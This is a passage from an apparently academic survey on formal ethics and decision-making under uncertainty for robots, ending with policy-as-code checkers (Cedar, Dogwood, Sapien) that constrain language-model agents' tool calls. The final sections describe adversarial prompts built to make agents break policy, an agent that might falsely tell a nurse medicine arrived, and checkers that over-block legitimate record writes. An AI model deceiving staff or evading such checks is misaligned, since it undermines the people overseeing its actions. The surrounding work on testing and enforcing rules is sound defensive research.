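*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a third ought, which requires the action with the highest expected utility given the agent's beliefs. Its example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten in the last eight hours. The patient ate an hour before admission, but a mistake in the chart leaves the anaesthetist 90% confident that the patient has not eaten.

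| Action | Value if the patient has not eaten | Value if the patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The three oughts differ in this case. Objectively, the anaesthetist ought to refuse. By dominance, the anaesthetist has no duty either way, since each action is better in one of the two situations. The expected utility of giving the anaesthetic is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared to 0 for refusing, so given these beliefs the anaesthetist ought to give it.

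This last answer depends on giving death a value of −1, which makes killing the patient only as bad as a successful anaesthetic is good. If death has a value of −100, the expected utility of giving the anaesthetic is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and the anaesthetist ought to refuse unless the probability that the patient hasn't eaten exceeds about 99%.

Dominance and expected utility can contradict each other. Suppose that giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and refusing is worth 1 if the patient has not eaten, and that both are worth 0 otherwise. Giving it is then the dominant action. But in the logic, the anaesthetist's beliefs about the patient can vary with the action. If the probability that the patient has not eaten is 10% given the anaesthetic and 90% given a refusal, the expected utilities are 0.2 and 0.9, so the anaesthetist ought to refuse. A robot that learns from its own records could form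 such beliefs by mistake. If it has usually driven slowly when the corridor was crowded, it might conclude that driving fast makes a crowd less likely. Its designer should make sure that its beliefs about a fact vary with its action only when the action affects that fact.

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, derives obligations from the expected value of the situation after an action. For the miners, the method works as follows:

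1. List the possible worlds and give each a value, here the number of miners saved.
2. For each action, keep only the worlds that it could lead to. Blocking A leaves "in A, ten saved" and "in B, none saved".
3. Average the values of the remaining worlds. This gives (10 + 0)/2 = 5 for blocking A, 5 for blocking B and (9 + 9)/2 = 9 for blocking neither.
4. The agent ought to perform an action with the highest average, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

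The logic also has conditional obligations. "Do *a*, given *p*" is true if *a* has the highest average and *p* is true after *a*. The condition doesn't remove any worlds from the average, so the average for blocking A is still 5, and "block A, given that the miners are in A" is false. In effect, Cignarale solves the puzzle as a subjectivist does, by rejecting lines 1 and 2. One of the printed axioms should be corrected to require that the action has the highest average. As printed, it makes "block A, given that the miners are not in B" true in a world where they are in A, although blocking A doesn't have the highest average.

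A larger limitation is that all worlds count as equally likely, so the result depends on how finely the programmer divides them. If the model distinguishes ten places where the miners could be in shaft B but only one in shaft A, blocking B saves 100/11 ≈ 9.1 miners on average, and the robot blocks B without any new evidence. Cignarale plans to add probabilities. Blocking a shaft would then be best only if the probability that the miners were in it was above 90%.

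### Duties that begin with a message

Sometimes an agent doesn't even know there is a decision to make. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, describe a physician, Uma, whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma has no duty to treat Sam until Sam's daughter Ann tells her about the illness. In their logic, an agent is obliged to perform an action if no other agent can perform it and the agent knows that every best way for events to continue includes that action.

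Before Ann's message, Uma can't rule out that Sam is healthy, in which case an offer of treatment would only be embarrassing. After the message she can, provided she knows that Ann doesn't lie. Ann has a duty to send it because Sam needs treatment, Uma doesn't know this, and Ann knows that Uma would act on the news.

A duty of this kind can't disappear when the agent learns more, because whatever is best in all the possibilities is still best in those that remain after some are ruled out. But a doctor can lose a duty by learning more. Suppose Uma is about to give a patient the usual drug, and a nurse knows that the patient is allergic to it. Pacuit and colleagues say that Uma has a default obligation to give the usual drug, because doing so is best in the most plausible cases. When the nurse mentions the allergy, Uma can rule those cases out, and she ought to give the alternative.

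Cignarale models a similar case with numbers. The usual drug almost always succeeds, but never in patients with the allergy, while the alternative succeeds 40% of the time. If the doctor doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, the averages are 50 and 40, so the doctor ought to give the usual drug. If the doctor knows that the patient has it, they are 0 and 40. For a colleague who knows about the allergy, informing the doctor and staying silent have the same average, because the calculation doesn't predict that the doctor will switch drugs. The colleague ought to inform the doctor only under an added condition that the doctor should know about the allergy. Pacuit and colleagues instead assume that everyone does what they know to be right, which gives the nurse a reason to speak.

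Neither of Pacuit and colleagues' notions of obligation fits the miners case. Blocking neither shaft never leads to the best outcome, so the rescuers can't be obliged to do it. If they regarded shaft A as the normal place for miners to be, they would have a default obligation to block it, however likely the miners were to be in the other shaft.

Pacuit and colleagues also apply their logic to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. According to the account they use, which later reporting has disputed, 38 neighbours noticed the attack and none called the police in time. Each knew that somebody ought to call, but not that they themselves ought to, so by the definition none of them had an individual duty. The same could happen if five hospital robots detect a patient's fall and each leaves the alarm to the others, so the hospital should specify which robot must raise it. *How Knowledge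 Triggers Obligation* (2021) extends an existing logic of this kind to describe how obligations change as agents learn.

### When ignorance excuses

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen consider the anaesthetist a good candidate for an excuse, because the anaesthetist's belief was justified, though false, and giving the anaesthetic was the right choice based on that belief. Excusing the anaesthetist doesn't excuse whoever made the mistake in the chart. An agent may also deserve an excuse because it doesn't know how to do what it ought to do, like a doctor who doesn't know how to stop a patient's bleeding.

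But ignorance can itself be a failure. Pacuit and colleagues contrast Uma with a hospital whose patient is having a heart attack. The hospital can't excuse itself by saying that nobody noticed, because it has a duty to know its patients' condition at all times. Pacuit and colleagues don't formalize this duty. If a robot's duties begin only when it learns of a request, a robot that never reads its messages has no duty to deliver anything. The hospital therefore needs a separate rule about what the robot must check and how often, and a robot that breaks this rule can't use the resulting ignorance as an excuse.

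To judge an excuse, an inspector needs to know what information the robot had at the time. Kolodny and MacFarlane hold that whether an "ought" statement is true depends on the information of whoever assesses it. An inspector who knows that the tunnel was clear can therefore truly say that the robot ought to have used it, even if the robot chose correctly given its sensor report. If the log records only routes and violations, the inspector can't tell this robot from one that ignored its sensors. The log should also record the sensor reports, how much the robot trusted them, and which checks it skipped.

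## How poor information changes a decision

A robot choosing between the tunnel and the ward corridor rarely has perfect information about either. Its information about the corridor can have five defects.

| Defect | Example | How a formal language records it | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | the corridor camera is off | neither "occupied" nor "not occupied" is among the facts | depends on how the rules treat missing facts |
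| Imprecise | "the corridor is probably clear" | a range of probabilities, or a ranking of situations by how normal or possible they are | may not determine the best action |
| Unreliable | the camera is right 95% of the time | a probability that the report is right | the robot should ignore the report below some level of reliability |
| Contradictory | the camera shows an empty corridor, but a nurse reports patients there | a statement and its negation, ideally with their sources | classical logic permits any conclusion |
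| Out of date | the last picture is ten minutes old | a time for each report, and a rule for deleting old ones | the report loses its value as the facts change |

### How reliable a report has to be

In the miners' puzzle, the rescuers can save nine of the ten miners for certain by blocking neither shaft. Suppose the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, and a report arrives about which one it is. The report is right with probability *r*. If the rescuers block the reported shaft, they save ten miners with probability *r* and none otherwise, which gives an average of

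10 × *r* + 0 × (1 − *r*) = 10*r*

This is more than nine only if *r* is above 0.9. A report that is right 85% of the time is much better than a guess, but the rescuers should still block neither shaft.

The value of information is the improvement in the average result that an agent can expect from having the information before it chooses. For the rescuers, the calculation is:

1. Without a report, the best action saves 9 miners.
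2. If the report is always right, they block the correct shaft and save 10, so perfect information is worth 10 − 9 = 1 life.
3. If *r* = 0.95, they block the reported shaft and save 9.5 on average, so the report is worth half a life.
4. If *r* is between 0.5 and 0.9, they block neither shaft whatever the report, so it is worth nothing.

The rescuers should therefore wait for the 95% report only if the delay costs less than half a life on average.

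Two reports can be valuable together even if neither is valuable by itself. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04, so if they agree, they are right with probability 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94, and the rescuers should block the reported shaft. If the reports disagree, which happens 32% of the time, the rescuers should block neither. This policy saves 10 × 0.64 + 9 × 0.32 = 9.28 miners on average, 0.28 more than the 9 they would save without the reports. An agent that evaluated its sources one at a time would ignore both reports and miss this gain. The gain depends on the reports being separate evidence, so it disappears if both repeat the same rumour.

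The probability that a report is true generally differs from the reliability of its source, though the two are equal in special cases, such as two equally likely shafts. Suppose the sensor at the tunnel entrance is right 95% of the time, whether or not the tunnel is obstructed, and that obstructions occur on 2% of trips. In 1,000 trips, the sensor detects 19 of the 20 obstructions and raises 49 false alarms on the other 980 trips. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28%, are true.

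An old report is unreliable even if it was once certain. Suppose that, each minute, there is a 1% chance that the miners all move to the other shaft. If the rescuers knew the miners' location *t* minutes ago, the probability that they are still there is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98ᵗ

This stays above 0.9 for 11 minutes, after which the rescuers should go back to blocking neither shaft. To do the same calculation, a robot needs to know when each report arrived and how quickly the facts change. A map of the walls may stay accurate for years, but a picture of people in a corridor is out of date within seconds.

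### When there are no exact probabilities

People often describe probabilities in words. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that accepts such words by converting them to ranges from the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. "Almost certain" means 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" means 75%, give or take 12. If the miners are "probably" in shaft A, the whole range is below 90%, so the rescuers should block neither shaft, and the imprecision does not affect the decision. If the miners are "almost certainly" in A, the range runs from 87% to 99%. Blocking A then saves between 8.7 and 9.9 miners on average, so the rescuers cannot tell whether it is better than blocking neither shaft, which saves nine for certain.

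Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, does without numbers. The agent has two separate rankings of outcomes, one by how normal they are and one by how much its user prefers them. Its conditional statements work like conditional obligations: "if it rains, ideally there is tea" is about the most preferred outcomes with rain, and "if it is overcast, it normally rains" is about the most normal outcomes with an overcast sky. The agent uses the two rankings in turn:

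1. It adds to the known facts whatever is normally true given those facts.
2. From the result, it keeps only what it cannot influence.
3. It acts to bring about the most preferred outcome that fits what is left.

In one example, an office robot sees that the sky is overcast. Its owner prefers tea and a warm office when it rains, and coffee and a cooler office otherwise. The robot concludes that it will rain, so it makes tea and sets the thermostat high. The second step keeps the robot from treating the thermostat's current setting as fixed.

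This method is weak because the agent decides what to believe before it considers how bad a mistake would be. Boutilier gives the example of a pedestrian who can save five minutes by running across a freeway instead of using a crosswalk. People who run across usually arrive safely, so an agent using this method would run. Suppose the five minutes are worth 1, being hit is worth −10,000, and the risk is 1 in 1,000. Running is then worth about 1 − 10 = −9 on average, compared to 0 for the crosswalk.

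Boutilier proves that an agent following the method loses at most ε × Δ on average, where ε is an upper bound on the probability that its default conclusions are wrong and Δ is the difference in value between the best and worst results. This limit is reassuring for a robot that makes tea, but for the pedestrian it is about 10, which is ten times the value of the five minutes.

For cases where neither possibility is more normal than the other, Boutilier offers an optimistic rule, which compares the best result of each action, and a cautious rule, which compares the worst. An agent with no idea whether it will rain leaves the umbrella at home under the optimistic rule and takes it under the cautious one. The cautious rule also gives the right answer for the miners, which is to block neither shaft, because that saves nine miners at worst, while blocking either shaft could save none. But it would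 give the same answer if blocking neither saved only one miner.

On Boutilier's account, an observation is worth making if it could change the agent's choice. An agent that follows the cautious rule will take the umbrella unless it learns that it won't rain, so only that news can change its choice. An agent that follows the optimistic rule will change its choice only if it learns that it will rain. The definition also allows for two observations that are useful only together, like the two 80% reports.

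### Degrees of possibility

Possibilistic decision theory gives an unlikely harm some weight without requiring probabilities. Each situation *s* has a degree of possibility π(*s*), from 0 for impossible to 1 for entirely possible. At least one situation must have degree 1, and the degrees need not add up to 1. Each result has a utility *u*, also between 0 and 1. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, describe a cautious rule by Dubois and Prade, which gives an action *f* the value

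min over all *s* of max(1 − π(*s*), *u*(*f*(*s*)))

where *f*(*s*) is the result of *f* in situation *s*. The less possible a situation is, the less a bad result in that situation can lower the action's value.

Suppose the ward corridor is clear with possibility 1 and occupied with possibility 0.4. A trip through the corridor is worth 0.9 if it is clear and 0 if it is occupied, while a trip through the tunnel is worth 0.7 either way.

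| Route | If the corridor is clear | If the corridor is occupied | Value (the minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward corridor | max(0, 0.9) = 0.9 | max(0.6, 0) = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tunnel | max(0, 0.7) = 0.7 | max(0.6, 0.7) = 0.7 | **0.7** |

The robot takes the tunnel. If a new report lowers the possibility that the corridor is occupied to 0.2, the corridor's value rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the robot takes the corridor instead. The choice changes when that possibility falls below 0.3.

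Another rule, the optimistic one, takes the maximum of min(π(*s*), *u*(*f*(*s*))). It gives the corridor 0.9 and the tunnel 0.7 in both cases, so the robot takes the corridor each time. According to *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012), the cautious rule is generally preferred because decision makers tend to be cautious.

Even the cautious rule can ignore how serious a harm is. If the possibility that the corridor is occupied is 0.2, the rule assigns the corridor a value of 0.8 whether meeting people there has a utility of 0, because the robot injures someone, or 0.75, because it only has to wait.

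The rule also assumes that degrees of possibility and utilities are on comparable scales. The robot compares the corridor's 0.8, which measures how certain it is that the corridor is unoccupied, to the tunnel's 0.7, which measures how good a tunnel trip is. *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (2013) makes this assumption explicit with a function that converts each degree of uncertainty into a degree of utility.

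The hospital may have meant its utilities only as a ranking, with a clear corridor first, the tunnel second and an occupied corridor last. Giving the tunnel 0.85 would have kept the same ranking, but the robot would then have taken the tunnel even after the new report. Fargier and Perny give a similar example where two sets of utilities with the same order lead to opposite choices. To use the rule properly, the hospital has to specify how unlikely an occupied corridor must be before it would prefer the corridor to the tunnel.

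Fargier and Perny also study "lifting rules", which need no such comparison. A lifting rule ranks one action above another if the situations in which the first does at least as well are together more plausible than those in which the second does at least as well. Under this rule, the robot takes the corridor whenever "clear" is more plausible than "occupied", however bad a collision would be. If plausibility is measured by probability, the preferences can also form a cycle, as the majority votes on the three routes did.

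A rule that never compares the two scales must either ignore an unlikely harm or treat it as certain. A rough comparison is better than none when people could get hurt.

### What a missing report means

If the corridor camera breaks, the robot receives no report. Whether it then enters depends on the difference between "not known to be occupied" and "known not to be occupied". In answer set programming (ASP), the first is "not occupied" and the second is "¬occupied". Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added the second kind of negation because traditional logic programs had no direct way to represent incomplete information. The hospital could write either of two rules:

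- enter ← not occupied
- enter ← ¬occupied

| Camera report | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| occupied | stay out | stay out |
| clear | enter | enter |
| none | enter | stay out |

Under the first rule, the robot is allowed to enter when the camera is broken. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a bus that may drive over a railway crossing in front of a train because a faulty sensor sent no signal. The two rules give the same results while the camera works, so the hospital won't discover the mistake unless it tests the robot with the camera switched off.

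A prohibition can fail in the same way. The hospital's ban on entering the corridor while staff are moving patients, which it wrote in the policy language AOPL, applies only if the program contains the fact "moving". If the robot has no information, the ban has no effect. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* gives a more cautious rule for the bus, which the hospital can adapt:

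¬permitted(enter) ← not ¬moving

This forbids entry unless the program has established that nobody is moving patients.

A robot that required proof of every fact before acting would rarely act. *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (2024) gives the example of assuming that a class will take place when there is no evidence that it has been cancelled. This is reasonable because schools normally announce cancellations. Similarly, a robot can assume a floor is dry if cleaners reliably record every spill. The designer should ask whether the robot would have received a report if the assumption were false, and what would happen if the robot acted on a false assumption.

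The robot can also try to find out. Slota, Baláž and Leite (2014), in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)*, discuss three rules for a person at a railway crossing:

- cross ← ¬train
- wait ← train
- listen ← not train, not ¬train

These rules also show how to handle outdated information, such as the fact "train" after a train has passed. If the program replaces "train" with "¬train", the person crosses at once and may be hit by a second train. The program should instead delete "train" without adding "¬train", so that the person listens. Similarly, when a report that the corridor is clear gets too old, the robot should delete it and look again.

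### Reports that contradict each other

Suppose a nurse reports that the corridor is occupied and the camera indicates that it is not. If the robot accepts both reports, classical logic lets it derive anything, such as permission to drive fast in the ward:

1. occupied (from the nurse)
2. ¬occupied (from the camera)
3. occupied ∨ permitted(fast) (from 1, since an "or" sentence is true if either part is)
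4. permitted(fast) (from 3, since 2 rules out the first part)

Paraconsistent logics block such derivations, often by giving up the last step. But that step is useful elsewhere. If the medicine is in the cabinet or the refrigerator, and it isn't in the cabinet, the robot should look in the refrigerator.

In ASP, a program that contains both "occupied" and "¬occupied" has no answer set. This prevents the robot from deriving permission to drive fast, but also from drawing any other conclusion, even about where to recharge. The robot therefore needs a fallback outside the program, such as stopping and calling for help.

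The program should also recover once someone finds the error. If engineers discover that the report "occupied" came from a faulty source, deleting that report should be enough to give the program an answer set again. Slota and colleagues show that an earlier method for updating programs could leave a program without an answer set even after such a deletion, and they present a method that restores one.

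If the robot knows how reliable its sources are, it can weigh them instead. Suppose a report that is right 95% of the time places the miners in shaft A, and an independent report that is right 80% of the time places them in B. The probability that they are in A is

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.19/0.23 ≈ 0.83

The first report alone would have justified blocking A. With the second, the probability falls below 0.9, so the rescuers should block neither shaft.

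Fox and Krause (2013), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, a paper based on a 1991 talk, weigh sources without numbers. Their approach keeps bodies of knowledge that may be inconsistent with each other separate, and records each argument together with its grounds. An argument can confirm, eliminate, support or oppose a statement. The statement is then:

- conceivable, if no argument eliminates it;
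- possible, if it is conceivable and some argument supports it;
- plausible, if it is possible and no argument opposes it;
- confirmed, if it is conceivable and some argument confirms it.

If the camera supports "the corridor is clear" and the nurse's report is evidence against it, the statement is possible but not plausible. The hospital could let the robot enter only when "clear" is at least plausible. But a single argument that eliminates a statement outweighs any number that confirm it, so the hospital has to choose carefully which sources can eliminate one.

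Fox and Krause cite some evidence that such coarse categories can be enough. In a study of about 400 patients with one of five gastrointestinal conditions, simple rules without probabilities and a program that calculated them were both right about 70% of the time, but the rules needed only half as much information about symptoms. In another study, a system without numbers gave different results from a probabilistic one only for uncommon diagnoses (a prior probability of 3% or less). That exception matters for a robot because serious accidents are also uncommon.

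### Judging a choice by looking back

Hypothetical retrospection is the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure for making moral choices under uncertainty. The agent imagines each possible outcome of its choice and asks whether it could still defend the choice afterwards. In Hansson's example, a person can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice, because the chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple, but someone who takes the apple cannot defend passing up that chance.

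Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into a program in 2023:

1. For each action, list the possible courses of events and their probabilities.
2. For each course of events, form the argument that the action was acceptable even though things turned out this way.
3. Reject the argument if, according to some moral principle, another action could have turned out better and also had prospects at least as good when the agent chose.
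4. Choose an action with no rejected arguments. If there is none, choose the action whose remaining arguments have the highest total probability.

In the miners example, the program would block neither shaft. If the miners turn out to have been in A, someone may complain that blocking A would have saved all ten. The rescuers can answer that, given what they knew, blocking A would have saved only five on average. They could not have defended blocking B in this way if all ten had died.

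Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the library's records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. If the library recommends the book, the student reads it with probability 0.6. The student passes with probability 0.7 after reading it and 0.3 otherwise. The probability of passing is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 with a recommendation and 0.3 without one. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out that the library used their data.

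| Values | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of not recommending | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing: 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing: 1; others find out: −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Passing: 1; others find out: −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | do not recommend |

In another test, the program gives passing a value of 1 and has a rule against misusing personal data. Recommending the book always breaks the rule, so the program rejects every argument for it. Without a recommendation, it rejects only the argument for the case where the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. This leaves a probability of 0 for recommending the book and 0.3 for not recommending it, so the program does not recommend it.

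When the only principle is to maximize a single kind of value, as in the table, the procedure always chooses an action with the highest expected value. Its advantages are that it can combine such a principle with absolute prohibitions and that it gives reasons a person can follow. But Kolker and colleagues warn that combining incompatible moral theories may produce the worst of both. Their program can also rank one kind of value above another, and the higher kind then takes priority however improbable it is. If holidays ranked above apples, a tiny chance of a holiday would outweigh any number of apples. The program doesn't work out the possible courses of events, so someone has to supply them.

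*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from single choices to sequences of actions. Its test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

The agent may also be uncertain about the moral preferences themselves. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that monitors the environment. How much the drone may disturb wildlife can depend on the season, the location and the views of people nearby, and these views can change after the drone is in use. Autili and colleagues propose that designers fix the legal and safety limits in advance and, for everything else, specify how the drone should learn people's preferences, update what it has learned and negotiate when preferences conflict. The paper is a research agenda and leaves open how a drone should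 choose while it is still unsure what people want.

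## Turning plain-language instructions into formal rules

Most of a hospital's rules are in handbooks written for people, so someone has to translate them into a formal language before a robot can apply them. For agents built on language models, another language model often does the translation.

Such an agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record of events so far, then proposes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "enter the ward corridor". A surrounding program carries out the call and reports the result. The simplest way to give the agent a rule is to write it in the prompt. The model will usually comply, but a long task gives it many chances to fail. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes a calculation by Matt Garman, head of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), that an agent that errs in 0.1% of its steps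 completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 35% of the time. The probability, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, is closer to 37%.

A separate program that checks every call the agent proposes against formal rules applies them the same way each time. The agent still needs its prompt, because the rules determine which calls are acceptable but not which would be helpful. The program also checks only calls, so it can't stop the agent from falsely telling a nurse that the medicine has arrived.

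### What a checker can prove

Cedar, a policy language from AWS, handles one call at a time. Cedar's documentation describes a single question, whether a request is authorized, to which the answer is "allow" or "deny". Two of the hospital's rules could look like this in Cedar:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"enter",
       resource == Corridor::"ward")
when { context.tunnelClosed };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"enter",
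       resource == Corridor::"ward")
when { context.patientsMoving };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, here the robot, and the context contains facts that the surrounding program supplies. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. A "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, so the hospital has to write any exception to a "forbid" rule into that rule's condition.

AWS explains on its open-source blog that a compiler turns Cedar policies into formulas covering every possible request, which a program called a solver can analyse. The hospital could use this to check whether its rules ever allow the robot to enter while patientsMoving is true. They don't, and the solver proves this for all requests, including ones nobody would have thought to test. A checker can also find a rule that never has an effect, or a set of rules that together block every request.

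These proofs don't show that the formal rule means the same thing as the English sentence. Suppose the handbook tells robots to keep out while staff are moving patients, and the translator links patientsMoving to a sensor that detects only beds. The proof still holds, but the robot will drive in while staff are moving patients in wheelchairs. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson similarly says that mathematics can show that a whole rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right.

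### From 88 medical rules to Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system that drafts Cedar policies from an agent's prompt, its tool descriptions and written policy documents:

1. A program converts the tool descriptions into a schema, a list of the possible actions and the fields each one can have.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the schema, the prompt and the documents, and drafts a set of rules.
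3. Cedar's own tools check the draft for bad syntax, for actions or fields that aren't in the schema, for rules without effect and for conflicts. The drafting model gets the error messages and up to three more attempts.
4. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the original sentences.
5. The drafting model revises the rules in response to both kinds of criticism, and the loop repeats until the draft is good enough.

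Mondl and colleagues tested their system on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that use electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier produced one with 88 rules, drafted by GPT-5.2 and expanded through a hazard analysis. They also programmed 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues gave their system the same 88 rules and, for a fair comparison, had a model copy further restrictions from Hong and colleagues' code into Cedar. They then replayed recorded runs and counted those in which Cedar would have blocked something. "Adversarial" tasks are prompts designed to make the agent break the policy.

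| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs that broke the 23 rules | Runs that Cedar blocked | Blocked, among runs that tried to write to a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | raw web requests | 39% | 91 of 300 (30%) | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | specific tools | 23% | 173 of 300 (58%) | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | specific tools and the 23 rules | 0% | 167 of 300 (56%) | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | raw web requests | 78% | 36 of 50 (72%) | 34 of 34 |
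| Adversarial | specific tools | 62% | 41 of 50 (82%) | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | specific tools and the 23 rules | 0% | 42 of 49 (86%) | 32 of 32 |

In the third row, Cedar blocks more than half of the runs, although none of them breaks the hand-programmed rules. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their system covers more of the policy. That is plausible, but mistranslated rules would also increase the number of blocked runs.

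They also write that Cedar's rate is consistently higher than the violation rate in the earlier work, but this is not true in the two rows with raw web requests. On the ordinary tasks, 39% of 300 runs is 117, and Cedar blocked 91. If both figures describe the same runs, Cedar let through at least 26 that broke one of the 23 rules.

The last column is more worrying because, on ordinary tasks where nobody was trying to misuse the agent, Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 runs that tried to write to a record. A single rule forbidding every such write would have scored 100% in all six rows. The two policy rules that blocked the most calls, 416 each, require the agent to restate which patient it means and to get confirmation before it writes anything. If the agent had nobody to ask in the recorded runs, these blocks may follow the policy correctly and still make the agent useless. Mondl and colleagues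 set out to measure coverage, not usefulness, and they warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict. To check the translation's accuracy, someone would have to review a sample of the blocked calls and decide which ones the 88 rules actually prohibit.

### Windows open more than 20%

A policy may also require an agent to do something that its user didn't ask for. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, work with the policy of an in-car assistant. When the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%". Their system translates this rule in three steps:

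1. A language model splits the policy into single rules and gives each a type. This one is an automatic action, and turning on the air conditioning triggers it.
2. In a second pass, the model looks for rules whose conditions a program can test. It writes down where to find the facts (the window positions), which values to look at (one per window), the comparison (more than), the threshold (20) and the action the assistant then owes (close that window).
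3. The system checks that the action exists and accepts these arguments. If it doesn't, the rule remains only as advice.

Suppose the driver's window is open 25% and the front passenger's 100%, while the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The assistant proposes to turn on the air conditioning and does nothing else. The system then reasons as follows:

1. It works out the state of the car after the proposed action. The windows would stay where they are.
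2. Two windows are above 20%, so the assistant owes two actions, closing the driver's and the front passenger's.
3. The assistant has neither performed nor proposed these actions, so the draft goes back with both missing calls attached.
4. The assistant adds them. The windows would now be at 0%, 0%, 0% and 10%, nothing is owed, and the system approves the draft.

The first step also catches an assistant that proposes to turn on the air conditioning and open every window to 50%, even if all the windows are closed beforehand, because the rule applies to the result of the action.

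The English sentence has at least two other readings. It could mean that if any window is open more than 20%, the assistant must close them all, including the one at 10%. Or it could mean that the assistant must close them only if all are open more than 20%, in which case it would close none. A formal checker would accept any of the three readings.

Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant.

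| | With the checks | Organizers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all three attempts | 16 | 15 |
| Tasks solved in at least one attempt | 24 | 20 |
| Tokens (pieces of text processed) per attempt | 362,000 | 82,000 |
| Time per turn | 19.2 s | 3.2 s |

An assistant in a car has to get things right every time. By that measure, the system solved one more task, and the wait was six times as long. It did best where a program can look up the answer, such as whether an identifier appeared in an earlier result. It did worst on ambiguous requests, solving only four out of ten tasks in all three attempts. A program can check that the assistant asked the driver a question and got a "yes", but not whether it needed to ask.

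### Single calls and sequences of calls

Cedar cannot express the duty to close the windows. It can forbid turning on the air conditioning while a window is open more than 20%, but the assistant then has to infer that closing the window would lift the restriction.

Cedar also gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). A rule such as "get approval before entering" works only if the surrounding program records the approval and passes it to Cedar as a fact. Dogwood, which AWS released in 2026, does this automatically. Its conditions can depend on whether something happened within a certain period, how many times it happened, or what a running total has reached. However, Cedar's analysis tools do not work on these conditions, so the hospital cannot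 use the solver on them.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, go further and describe whole sequences. Their policies resemble the patterns that programmers use to search text, with tool calls in place of letters:

- *a* . *b* means *a* and then *b*;
- *a* + *b* means one or the other;
- *a*\* means *a* any number of times;
- *a* ‖ *b* means both, with their steps mixed in any order.

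The agent may make a call if its previous calls, followed by the new one, form the beginning of an allowed sequence. The interleaving symbol avoids having to list every order in which the steps of different errands can be combined. If each errand's steps stay in order, two errands of two steps each can be combined in 6 ways, and three such errands in 90.

A Sapien policy can also store the result of one call and compare later calls with it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay an amount that matches an invoice it has read. A plain list of permitted tools that allowed reading and paying would let the agent pay any sum to anyone.

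The rules for some requests can't be fully written in advance. If the user says "do the tasks on my TODO list", the policy at first permits only fetching the list, and a model writes the rest of the policy once the list is fetched. Ordinary code can't check other conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, so the policy calls a language model to answer a yes-or-no question.

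| Language | What a rule judges | Can it depend on earlier calls? | Can it demand an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | one call | only through facts supplied from outside | no |
| Dogwood | one call | yes | no |
| In-car rules | the state after the proposed calls | yes | yes |
| Sapien | a sequence of calls | yes, including their results | no |

Sapien generates a new policy for each request, because sending money can be right for one request and theft for another, but the 88 medical rules apply to every task. A hospital would probably want both fixed rules and policies written for each request.

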